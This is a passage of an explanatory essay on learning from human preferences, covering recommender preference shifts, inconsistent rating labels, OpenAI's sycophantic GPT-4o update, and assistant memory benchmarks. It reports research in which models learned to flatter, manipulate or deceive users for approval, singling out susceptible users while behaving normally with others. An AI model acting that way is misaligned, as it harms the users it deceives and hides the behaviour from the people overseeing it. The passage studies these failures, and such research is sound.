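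We should expect simulations to conflict, because each needs a rule for how tastes respond to recommendations, and that rule largely determines the result. T-RECS represents a user's tastes as a list of numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow that can rotate a little towards each item the user chooses. Suppose Nadia's arrow starts at 90 degrees to the arrow for westerns, and each western she chooses closes 5% of the remaining angle. After 20 westerns the angle is 32 degrees, and after 50 it is 7. Under this rule, any recommender that gets her to keep choosing westerns will make her a fan of them. If the rule instead made her tire of whatever she had just watched, the same recommender would drive her away from westerns. Neither simulation is evidence about which rule describes real people.

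In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh used a simulation of political opinion to show that a simple recommender could learn to polarise its users. Sparr (2022) extended their work in a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*. He reports that the polarisation occurred when simulated users were modelled as becoming more extreme after exposure to opposing views. Sparr says his own results are not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening, or even that it is possible with current systems.

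These simulations can show what a recommender would learn to do if people responded in a certain way. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a whole sequence of actions. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over many months, rather than only the next click, can therefore have an incentive to make people easier to please. For example, it could get more clicks by turning people with mixed tastes into fans of one genre, if those fans click more reliably. A chatbot trained on its users' approval could have a similar incentive.

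Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to estimate such effects before a company launches a new recommender. They trained a neural network on past interactions to learn how tastes change, rather than writing a rule themselves. The network estimates a person's preferences at the next step from their history of recommendations and choices. The researchers assumed that a formula similar to Bradley-Terry links those preferences to choices. Training adjusts the network until the formula, applied to its estimated preferences, predicts the choices people made.

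The researchers can then use the trained network to simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet. The network estimates Nadia's current preferences, the new recommender selects items for her, and the formula simulates which one she picks. The researchers add this simulated choice to her history and repeat the process. After many runs, they have a forecast of how the new recommender would change her tastes.

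To judge whether a forecast change is worrying, Carroll and colleagues compared it with two baselines, the person's initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random. The random recommender stands in for having no recommender. They scored the person's choices under their current preferences and under each baseline. If Nadia's choices score high under her current preferences but low under a baseline, the recommender has moved her preferences far from that baseline. They trained the penalised versions of the recommender to maximise the sum of all three scores, whereas the usual objective includes only the score under current preferences.

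Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users because they could check the estimates against true preferences only in a simulation. The users' tastes adapted to what the users expected the recommender to offer, a rule taken from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Some tastes also made users' choices more predictable, and so more profitable for the recommender. The table shows how valuable the chosen items were by each standard.

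| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises the next choice, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised reinforcement-learning recommender scored highest when judged by users' current preferences, but it had shifted nearly all users' tastes into one narrow region. Judged by their initial preferences, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The recommender that maximised only the next choice had the same effect to a lesser degree.

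The penalty worked, but with reinforcement learning it reduced the value by current preferences by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless describe the loss of engagement as slight. The penalised version of the recommender that maximised the next choice did better by all three standards, but Carroll and colleagues regard its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary, so this may not happen elsewhere.

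A company could not train on its users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders entirely on users simulated by the network. The penalised recommender again kept tastes much closer to both baselines, but the network underestimated how much harm the unpenalised recommender did. When users' choices were judged by their preferences under random recommendations, the network estimated their value at 1.48, but the true value was −1.83. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, so a company could use its estimates to choose between them, but could misjudge whether a single recommender was safe.

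The main limitation, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, is that they built the simulation to reward changing users' tastes. The simulation shows that their method can detect and reduce the problem where it exists. Whether a real service has the problem depends on how strongly people's tastes respond to recommendations and whether some tastes are more profitable than others.

### Simulated listeners and real ones

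Researchers can check a simulation by starting it from real people's histories and comparing its later behaviour with theirs. Ungruh, Bellogín and Pera (2025), in *From Previous Plays to Long-Term Tastes*, did this with five years of music listening by 1,262 people aged 12 to 25 at the start. They trained recommenders on the first six months. They used the next six to fit a model of each person's choices, in which people favour genres they have listened to often or recently. The simulation covered the second six months and the following four years, retraining the recommender about once a week on the simulated choices.

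The match score compares the genres of newly discovered artists in the simulation and in reality, where 1 means an identical mix. The score fell at every age, noticeably within the first few months. Among those who were 13 at the start, it fell from 0.68 in the first four weeks to 0.58 after a year and 0.50 by the age of 17. The table shows what had changed for this group.

| Time | Alternative music, real | Alternative music, simulated | New artists in four weeks, real | New artists in four weeks, simulated |
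|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.1% | 21.1% | 13.9 | 18.7 |
| After a year | 15.7% | 23.8% | 7.8 | 18.8 |
| Age 17 | 12.9% | 21.6% | 6.8 | 8.9 |

Ungruh and colleagues found that real teenagers gradually lost interest in alternative music, but simulated teenagers did not. They had expected the simulation to fail mainly for children, whose tastes did change faster, but it was no more accurate for young adults.

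Some of the decline may come from the measure. A genre mix based on seven artists is much more erratic than one based on 14, so even a perfect model of a teenager's taste would match the mix less well once the teenager was discovering fewer artists. The data also include only the first time someone listens to each artist. A fan who has already found most of the well-known alternative bands will discover fewer new ones, even if they play the old ones every day.

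The check still counts against long simulations based on past behaviour. It does not show that recommenders have no effect on tastes, since friends, fashion and growing up could have changed these people's listening along with any recommendations they received. But a model that goes wrong within months is a poor basis for forecasting how a recommender will affect people over several years. Carroll and colleagues' network is more flexible, and they used it to forecast only ten steps ahead. A company could test such a network in its ordinary experiments by forecasting how two recommenders would change people's choices, assigning users to the two at random, and checking whether the forecast difference appeared.

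### Which preference to judge by

Even a company that could perfectly forecast changes in people's preferences would still have to decide whether those changes were good. The usual measure of success is how well recommendations satisfy people's preferences at the time. If tastes can change, a recommender can score well by changing them instead of improving its recommendations, as the unpenalised reinforcement-learning recommender did in the simulation.

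Judging by earlier preferences removes that incentive, but it also counts every new interest as a failure. It would hold a 17-year-old to the music they liked at 13. Carroll and colleagues call it a very crude standard and say nobody should want a system that tries to keep people's tastes as they are. Their own results show the risk of serving outdated tastes. The items users chose from the penalised reinforcement-learning recommender were worth 6.21 by their initial preferences but 5.28 by their current ones.

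The preferences someone would have had without the recommender seem a fairer standard, because they allow for growing up and changing fashions. But it is hard to define "without the recommender". Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare people with versions of themselves who had access to everything and could take it all in. Random recommendations are a practical substitute, but they also influence people. If 40% of a catalogue is action films, about 40% of a random page will be too, and a person whose tastes follow what they see will drift towards action. Someone who has used recommenders since childhood also has no uninfluenced adult taste to compare with.

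Nadia might learn to enjoy opera through a series of well-chosen recommendations, or she might come to like angry political clips, which she used to avoid. Either change is good by the standard of her later preferences, and a departure from both her earlier preferences and those she would have had without the recommender. None of these three standards therefore distinguishes the change towards opera from the change towards the clips.

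Carroll and colleagues respond by adding the three values together, so that a recommender has to do reasonably well on all of them. They weight the values equally, but the ranking depends on the weights. The unpenalised reinforcement-learning recommender would score highest in their table if each baseline counted for less than about a sixth as much as current preferences. The penalised one would score highest if each baseline counted for more than about a quarter as much. No experiment can determine the right weights, because they express how much a person's past or hypothetical tastes should matter compared with their present ones.

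It may help to ask people what they would like to become interested in. If Nadia had said she wanted to get into opera, her change would satisfy something she wanted beforehand, even though her earlier ranking put opera last. She probably would not have asked to enjoy angry clips. People cannot foresee every interest they will be grateful for, so a service should not treat an unrequested change as harmful in itself. It could use the comparison with random recommendations as Carroll and colleagues first propose, to flag large changes for someone to look into. It could then tell the affected users how their viewing had shifted and offer them a month without personalisation. If most went back to their old favourites that month, the recommender had probably changed their choices more than their tastes.

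## Human judgements used to train language models

Chatbot developers also rely on imperfect signals of what people like, because they train their models on people's judgements of earlier answers. A language model can learn to write new answers that exploit errors in those judgements, whereas a film recommender can only choose between existing films.

### From labels to answers

Training with preference labels starts from a model that can already write reasonable answers. People choose between pairs of its answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model, usually a second language model, which gives each answer a single score. Training fits these scores to the choices with the Bradley-Terry formula.

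The reward model can score answers that nobody has judged, so the developer can use it to train the chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the language model writes answers to a prompt, the company rates them using one or more reward signals, and training makes highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

Careless labels do limited damage if they are random. Suppose 80% of people with an opinion prefer a clear answer to a muddled one, but a fifth of the labels come from people who have no opinion and pick at random. The clear answer still wins 74% of comparisons. Its lead in Bradley-Terry score falls from 1.39 to 1.05, but the order stays the same.

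Suppose a fifth of people have no opinion on whether a frank answer is better than a flattering one, and 60% of the rest prefer the frank answer. If those without an opinion always pick the flattering answer because it sounds nicer, the frank answer wins only 48% of comparisons, so training favours flattery.

### Rating the same thing twice

Few datasets can show how consistent labels are, because developers rarely ask anyone to judge the same answer twice. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated or similar items in two datasets of ratings. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recorded 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Participants rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 that participants did not see. For *PluriHarms*, Li,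 Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts ranged from innocent questions to requests for help with serious crimes.

Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair of similar items inconsistent if the same person's ratings of them differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 19.9% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. In the most extreme PRISM case, someone typed "Hello", received the same polite greeting each time, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

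The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the pairs made the same request in different words. In the other four, they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. In 106 cases, people rated that prompt more than 15 points higher. The 35.7% includes these sensible answers, which make up 44% of the answers counted as inconsistent.

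The three equivalent pairs are a better test. Across them, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30.

| Request | Average harm rating, first wording | Average harm rating, second wording | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

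Many people gave the two app prompts very different ratings, but these differences nearly cancelled out in the average, as random errors would. The average ratings of the reactor prompts, from about 90 people, still differed by 15 points. The wording may have distorted their judgement, or they may not have considered the requests equivalent. One prompt mentioned maximising power output, which could sound like a legitimate engineering goal to someone who knows little about reactors. Ghafouri and colleagues also tested new variations in wording, but with only 15 participants, of whom two (about 13%) were inconsistent.

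The PRISM figure has a different problem. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold finds 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and an inconsistency rate of 54.9% instead of 19.9%. Most pairs in the larger set are probably different models' answers to the same prompt. PRISM displayed up to four such answers at the start of each conversation, which would produce roughly 42,000 pairs. Someone who gives one model's answer 80 and another's 40 is expressing a preference between the two answers, which is not an inconsistency.

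Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, and that ratings within a pair differed by 23.7 points on average. Both figures fit the larger set better. If only 19.9% of pairs differed by 15 points or more, those pairs would have to differ by almost 60 points on average to give an overall average of 23.7.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 65 pairs of identical answers to identical prompts that the same person rated at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these pairs, both answers also came from the same model. But they don't report how many identical pairs received similar ratings. The 65 inconsistent pairs would be half of the total if there were 130 identical pairs, but only a tenth if there were 650.

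Some of these inconsistencies may come from the slider. Kirk and colleagues found a spike in ratings at exactly 50, where the slider started, from people who hadn't moved it. After the first turn of a conversation, participants saw two answers from the same model side by side. The answers could be identical, and a participant might then have moved only one slider. Ghafouri and colleagues print nine examples of inconsistent PRISM ratings, and four of them, including the greeting, contain a 50. They describe the ratings as coming from different occasions but don't say how far apart they were. The whole task, including a survey, took participants 70 minutes on average, so the repeated ratings provide little evidence about whether opinions last for weeks.

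Inconsistent ratings also don't always produce inconsistent preference labels. If someone becomes more generous during the session and rates everything 20 points higher, their earlier and later ratings of an answer will differ, but they will still prefer the same answer in each pair.

### Four explanations for an inconsistent rating

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether labels reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. They divide answers into four categories, each requiring a different response. The table shows how they classified the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical.

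| Category | Explanation | Example | Cases | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no opinion but answers anyway | A greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | The person forms an opinion from whatever stands out at the time | A neutral answer about a controversial celebrity rated 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask a better question and interpret with caution |
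| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | An answer that merely repeats the prompt rated 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real opinion, though it may not be settled | Agreement with a political statement rated 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training and preserve disagreement |

The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 cases. The share among all labels may be different, because the sample included only cases whose ratings differed by at least 15 points. The greeting may account for three of the 44 cases, since its three ratings form three pairs and each pair differs by at least that much.

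The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They called a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible preference that would explain the ratings. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar remarks in that category. They present the strong link between content type and category as support for their scheme, but their method of classifying cases made such a link likely. If some of the ratings of 50 came from unmoved sliders, those cases belong under measurement artefacts.

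Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their classifications are interpretations and that other researchers might disagree on borderline cases. The distinction is still useful to developers, who can leave greetings out if people have no opinion about them. If people rate an answer about a celebrity differently depending on whether they value neutrality or directness, developers can ask about each quality separately.

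Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a label measures what the developer intended. One person may understand "helpful" as informative, while another understands it as comforting. Each could repeat their own ratings perfectly, but a reward model trained on their combined labels would treat the two meanings as one. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the instructions and checking statistically whether questions work differently for different groups.

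### Whether the errors favour one side

Developers can add a reliability estimate for each person to the Bradley-Terry model, so that erratic raters have less influence on the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge such methods, but argue that a single model of noise would blur the differences between their four categories. They also argue that the errors lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average. They conclude that treating all raters equally makes the combined judgement more permissive, and report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

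This argument uses a different measure of inconsistency, because no one in PluriHarms rated a prompt twice. For each person, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected from randomly chosen prompts

A low ratio means that a rater gives similar ratings to all prompts on a topic such as child safety. But Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately included prompts with different levels of harm, so a careful rater should rate them differently.

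Suppose one rater gives every prompt about drugs 90 and every prompt about banking 30. Her ratings don't vary within either theme, so her ratio is zero. Another rater ignores the theme and gives mild requests 10, moderate ones 50 and severe ones 90. His ratio is at least 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues would interpret as no better than random, even if he would give the same ratings the next day. If both themes contain equal numbers of mild, moderate and severe requests, his average is 50 and hers is 60. He therefore looks less consistent and more permissive than she does, although his ratings contain no error.

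Other results in the paper fit this concern. In a model that also included raters' characteristics, differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance in the ratio, and differences between people for about a tenth. The ratio may therefore depend more on which prompts belong to a theme than on how reliable a rater is. People may also have less settled opinions on some themes than on others.

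The published figure of 18.6% probably adds together two separate results. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated verdicts by panels of five raters on 150 prompts. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels drawn from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts (11.3%), and panels drawn from the less consistent half did so on 11. Together these make up 18.7% of the prompts. Removing the less consistent half of raters therefore changed 11.3% of the verdicts.

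The choice of prompts also made changes in the verdict more likely. Li, Mire and colleagues took 64% of the prompts from the middle three of 11 harm levels, where a small shift in the average can change the verdict. Most training data probably contain a smaller share of borderline cases.

Even if some raters really are more permissive, developers can correct for this fairly easily by estimating how strict each rater is, much as Koren's model adjusted for Netflix customers who gave generous ratings. When a rater compares two answers, their general leniency cancels out anyway.

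The reactor prompts are better evidence of an error in a consistent direction. If one wording makes most people underestimate the harm, adjusting for individual raters won't remove the effect. Developers would have to vary the wording to detect it. Surface features also affected ratings in PRISM. Answers scored higher if they were longer or ended with a question, and lower if they were refusals or contained phrases such as "As an AI". These features explained only 6% of the variation, and some people may have good reasons to like longer answers. But if people like an answer partly because it looks thorough, a language model can learn to produce answers that look more thorough without being more accurate.

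### Approval from live users

Developers can also collect judgements from people who use the finished product. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT lets users rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophancy" for the single-minded pursuit of human approval, including flattery and excessive agreement. OpenAI wrote that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

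The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a small change in weighting can have this effect. Nadia has argued with her manager and tells the assistant that she will resign tomorrow. One answer suggests waiting a few days, and another praises her courage.

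| Weight given to user approval | Score for suggesting a delay | Score for applauding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 5.0 | 9.0 |

The response that applauds the user scores highest once approval counts for more than a third of the total. Nadia's thumbs up might accurately reflect how the answer made her feel, but it would be little evidence of whether the advice was good.

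Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a trial with a small number of users gave mostly positive results. Such trials measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers, and how much people used the model. They had much the same weakness as the new training signal, since a model that learned to please users would also do well in them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to rely on the positive results.

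By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI also announced that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good. It planned an optional early testing phase and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions. Neither account reports whether these planned changes worked.

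The episode does not show how much of the change came from the thumbs signal. The update also included newer training data and changes to memory, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Separating the causes would have required comparing versions trained with and without each change, and OpenAI published no such comparison.

Experiments published in 2024 by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and co-authors provide more direct evidence of how training on users' approval can affect a model. They used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, and some models learned to manipulate or deceive users to win their approval. When only a small minority of users were susceptible, models could learn to identify and target them while behaving normally with everyone else.

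Average approval would hardly reveal this. Suppose 98 of 100 users rate a model 7 out of 10 both before and after an update, while two susceptible users raise their ratings from 7 to 10 because the model now tells them what they want to hear. The average rises from 7.00 to 7.06, which looks like a slight improvement. A developer would have to read those two users' conversations to find the problem. As with the simulated recommenders, the results show what a model can learn but not how often this happens with real people.

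### Improving the labels

The simplest way to find unreliable labels is to ask people to judge some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between to make the first rating harder to remember. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project.

The recommended 15 to 20 repeats per person would only identify extreme cases. Someone who is inconsistent a fifth of the time could easily be inconsistent on one to eight of 20 repeats, or 5% to 40%. With 100 repeats, the likely range narrows to between 12% and 28%. A developer comparing types of question instead of people could use fewer repeats per person, because it could combine everyone's answers to each type.

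Second ratings of films have improved recommendations, but Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model after removing inconsistent labels. A fair test would train one reward model on the filtered labels and another on the original labels with the same number removed at random. New raters could then compare answers from chatbots trained with each model. If filtering had only removed labels from the more permissive raters, the first chatbot might refuse more requests without giving better answers.

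Developers can also ask how much people prefer one answer to another. A simple comparison records a choice between two almost equal answers in the same way as a choice between a brilliant answer and a useless one. PRISM's sliders distinguish these cases, and Kirk and colleagues treated small gaps as ties when they ranked models. They acknowledge that the sliders require more thought and add noise. Recording whether someone had moved each slider would at least separate a deliberate 50 from a missing answer. Letting people say they have no opinion would also help. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that survey answers change dramatically when people have an "I don't know" option.

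Some disagreement between people is worth keeping. Li, Mire and colleagues found that models adapted to an individual predicted that person's harm ratings significantly better than models that aimed for a consensus. If people disagreed only because of random errors, knowing someone's other ratings would not help. However, part of the gain could come from learning whether a person is generally strict or lenient. Without repeated ratings, it is also hard to tell how much further the predictions could improve.

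A person's background is a poor substitute for their own ratings. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits included. A developer that adjusted answers to a user's age or politics would therefore miss most of what makes that user's judgements different.

No single model is likely to suit everyone either. In PRISM's American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a person's first choice when its answer to an opening prompt appeared alongside the others. Some of this disagreement is probably random error, because people may choose almost arbitrarily between answers they like equally. Where people do want different things, a developer has to learn what each user prefers or let them choose.

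## Assistants that remember the user

An assistant can learn what each user prefers by keeping notes. If Nadia's assistant has a record of her earlier requests, it can adapt its answers without making her repeat herself, and the developer doesn't need to train a separate model for her. But notes also create errors that an assistant without memory could not make.

### From conversation to note to answer

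A language model does not retain past conversations, so other software has to record something from them, choose among the records when a new request arrives, and add the chosen ones to the model's input. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of doing this. In the simplest, called file memory, a language model condenses older conversation into one text file, and the assistant reads the whole file every time. The second stores every message word for word and searches the collection. The other two, Mem0 and MemOS, use a language model to write separate memories and then search those.

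The search software converts each memory and the new request into lists of numbers, so that texts about similar subjects get similar lists. It then returns the memories whose lists are closest to the request's, up to a maximum of ten.

Each step can go wrong. Nadia might order jasmine tea for her sister, and the assistant might record that Nadia likes it. A correct note can go out of date, for instance if she starts a job with early shifts and no longer wants long films on weeknights. A current note can still be wrong for the occasion, like the one about non-violent films, which applied only to an evening with her parents. The search may also fail to return the right note to the model.

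### Life events that imply a new preference

The 13-week survey of people's preferences described earlier was part of the work on HorizonBench, which tests whether models detect that a preference is out of date. Real conversations are unsuitable for this test because nobody knows exactly when or why a user's preference changed. Li, Paranjape and colleagues therefore used language models to generate six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. The average history is about 163,000 tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of a 400-page book.

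The simulated users reveal their preferences as they chat. Each life event then has a 15% chance of changing two to five of those preferences. The user mentions the event but not the new preferences, which sometimes come up in later conversations.

One simulated user runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a break-up in September, she responds well to comforting stories and asks for more. After a fire at her restaurant and several other events, the generator changes her preference from stories to step-by-step plans. In December, the night before a radio debate, she asks for a confidence boost, and the model has to pick the best of five replies. The correct reply is a three-step plan, and one of the wrong replies is a story about walking to City Hall, which fits her old preference.

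The test has 4,245 such questions, 59% of them about preferences that had changed. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

The low scores partly reflect how Li, Paranjape and colleagues selected the questions. Five models tried each candidate question without the full history, and the question was kept only if all five got it wrong. This removed questions that a model could answer from the wording alone, but it also favoured questions where the most natural reply is wrong. If the five models had guessed independently, all five would have been wrong on about 33% of the questions. Only 9.4% of the 45,006 candidates were kept, so the replies usually contained useful clues, and the questions that remained were those where the clues misled all five models. A model that overlooks the relevant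 history and relies on such clues will do worse than one that guesses.

When only three of the five models had to fail, the average score was 38.9% and the best was 73.7%. The 52.8% score therefore comes from deliberately hard questions, and an assistant would probably do better on typical requests.

### How much the old preference matters

Models correctly answered 25.1% of the questions about changed preferences and 27.9% of those about unchanged ones. Since they did almost as badly when preferences had stayed the same, most of the difficulty has nothing to do with change.

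When models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the old one 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong replies. Models gave about 75 wrong answers for every 100 questions about changed preferences. Of those, 22 matched the old preference and 19 would have done so by chance, so a bias towards the old preference accounts for only about three of the 75.

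Even this small excess depends on which model generated the conversations. Models chose the old preference in 38.2% of their errors on conversations generated by OpenAI's o3, but in 25.7% on those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% on those by Gemini 3 Flash. The last two supplied more than three-quarters of the questions. The 25% baseline may also be wrong. The old preference came from the user's own history, while a language model wrote the other wrong options to contrast with the right one, so the old preference may have looked more plausible to begin with. Giving models the same replies without the history would show how attractive each one is by itself. The accuracy gap is more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three generators.

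Some variations of the test produced larger effects. When the question came within two weeks of the user last expressing the preference, the accuracy gap grew to 5.7 points and the old preference accounted for 47.7% of errors, though only 233 of those questions concerned a changed preference. Li, Paranjape and colleagues also rewrote o3's conversations to make the preferences more explicit in one version and less explicit in another. Both versions increased the old preference's share of errors, to 49.7% and 58.8%, while overall accuracy changed by less than a point. The researchers explain each increase separately, but the share may simply be sensitive to details of wording.

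### Stating the change outright

Two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, answered a separate set of 200 questions in three versions. The first version included the full history. The second kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, mentioned the event or later expressed the new preference. The third added one sentence in which the user stated the new preference.

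| Input | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations and the stated change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing about 95% of the text did not improve either score, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding the sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for Astra (95% interval 14.5 to 29.5) and 11 points for Argon (95% interval 3 to 19).

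A control makes the result for Argon less clear. On 195 of the questions, Li, Paranjape and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence, about clearing out an email inbox, instead of stating the change. This left Astra's score almost unchanged but raised Argon's by 4.6 points. Stating the change raised Astra's score by 21 points more than the irrelevant sentence did. For Argon the difference was about 6 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence that a model failed to infer the change is therefore strong only for Astra.

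Astra was still wrong about half the time when it was shown the new preference. Some of the replies may not express their intended preference clearly. When the two models read replies one at a time and chose which of five preferences each reply expressed, they picked the intended one only 82% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to between 40% and 43% when it received ten retrieved messages instead of the full history. A keyword search returned the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while a random selection of the same size would have returned it for 22.1%. A message about a new job shares few words with a request for a film, so a search based on similarity is unlikely to return it.

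### Inferring a change or asking about it

The benchmark counts the new preference as the right answer, but it is debatable whether an assistant should infer it. Li, Paranjape and colleagues checked 60 questions with three human annotators, who read the user's profile, the old preference and the user's messages about the event. At least two of the three chose the generator's new preference in 86.7% of cases, and in 83.3% of the cases where the event was the only evidence for it.

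The new preferences are therefore not arbitrary. But the annotators knew which preference was in question, and being asked what it was after the event hinted that it had changed. Their answers show that the changes make sense as a story, but not that real restaurant owners start to prefer lists after a fire.

The survey of real people suggests that such changes are uncommon. Its upper estimate was that 17.5% of planned events caused several large changes, affecting 2.6 of the six linked preferences on average. Any one of the six therefore had about an 8% chance of changing in this way, or somewhat more counting events that changed only one preference. An assistant that learned from HorizonBench to expect a change more often than not would make many mistakes with real users.

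Whether the assistant should ask depends on the evidence that a preference has changed and on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a wrong answer is a loss of 1 for Nadia and a question is a loss of 0.1. After she mentions a new job, the chance that she no longer wants long films might be 8%. Keeping the old preference then has an expected loss of 0.08, slightly less than asking. If she also turns down two long films, the chance might rise to 50%, and keeping the old preference would have an expected loss of 0.5. If the assistant could guess the new preference correctly 80% of the time when there is one, switching to its guess would be right only 40% of the time, an expected loss of 0.6. Asking is now the best option because its loss is still 0.1.

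For a film suggestion, the assistant could also pick something short, tell her it did so because of her early shifts, and let her object. It should ask before spending her money or sending a message in her name.

### When users see their own memories in an answer

Even a correct and current note may not improve an answer. "Over-personalisation" is the use of personal information where it is unnecessary, distracting or intrusive. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how people react to answers that use stored memories about them. Participants used ChatGPT to build a profile from their past conversations and added events from the previous month. For each of a participant's past queries, the researchers retrieved nine entries from these memories. One of three language models then wrote two answers, one with the entries and one without.

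The analysis covers 821 judgements by 87 people. The models received one of three instructions: to use memories only when they would meaningfully improve the answer (conservative), to use them where relevant (ordinary), or to bring in personal context whenever possible (aggressive).

| Instruction | Preferred the answer without memory | Preferred the answer with memory | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
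| Conservative | 40.6% | 43.3% | 16.1% |
| Ordinary | 41.9% | 38.7% | 19.4% |
| Aggressive | 49.3% | 34.6% | 16.2% |

If there were about 270 judgements for each instruction, the gap of 3.2 points under the ordinary instruction would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so neither answer was clearly more popular. The gap of 14.7 points under the aggressive instruction is probably real, although the margin should be somewhat wider than 11 points because each person judged about nine pairs.

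These percentages do not apply to all requests. A language model ranked up to 100 pairs per person by how much difference memory made, and participants saw only the top 15. Memory may have made little difference in many of the other pairs. The selected pairs probably include both the cases where memory helped most and those where it was most intrusive, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting. The model without memory responded with a question about what "them" meant, while the model with memory used a note about a Spider-Man trilogy to identify three films. The participant slightly preferred the answer with memory. Another participant needed to schedule work on a presentation. The model with memory suggested noon because the profile described that as the person's most productive time, but the participant much preferred the answer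 without memory. That answer was also longer and had more headings, which may have mattered more than the remark about noon.

Results also varied by model. Under the ordinary instruction, people preferred the answer with memory more often than the one without for GPT-5.2 (44.1% to 34.9%) and Claude Opus 5 (48.1% to 36.5%), but less often for Gemini 3.1 Pro (30.7% to 59.5%). A company therefore has to test memory with the model it plans to use.

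Another language model would be a poor substitute for human judges. In the 291 pairs where people had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and a publicly available reward model 81%. Training an assistant on the models' scores would encourage it to mention personal details more often than users want.

### How well anyone could predict these choices

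Ten participants judged some of the same pairs of answers again three days later. In 51 of 75 cases, or 68%, they preferred the same answer as before. Researchers can use this rate to estimate how well a perfect predictor could do.

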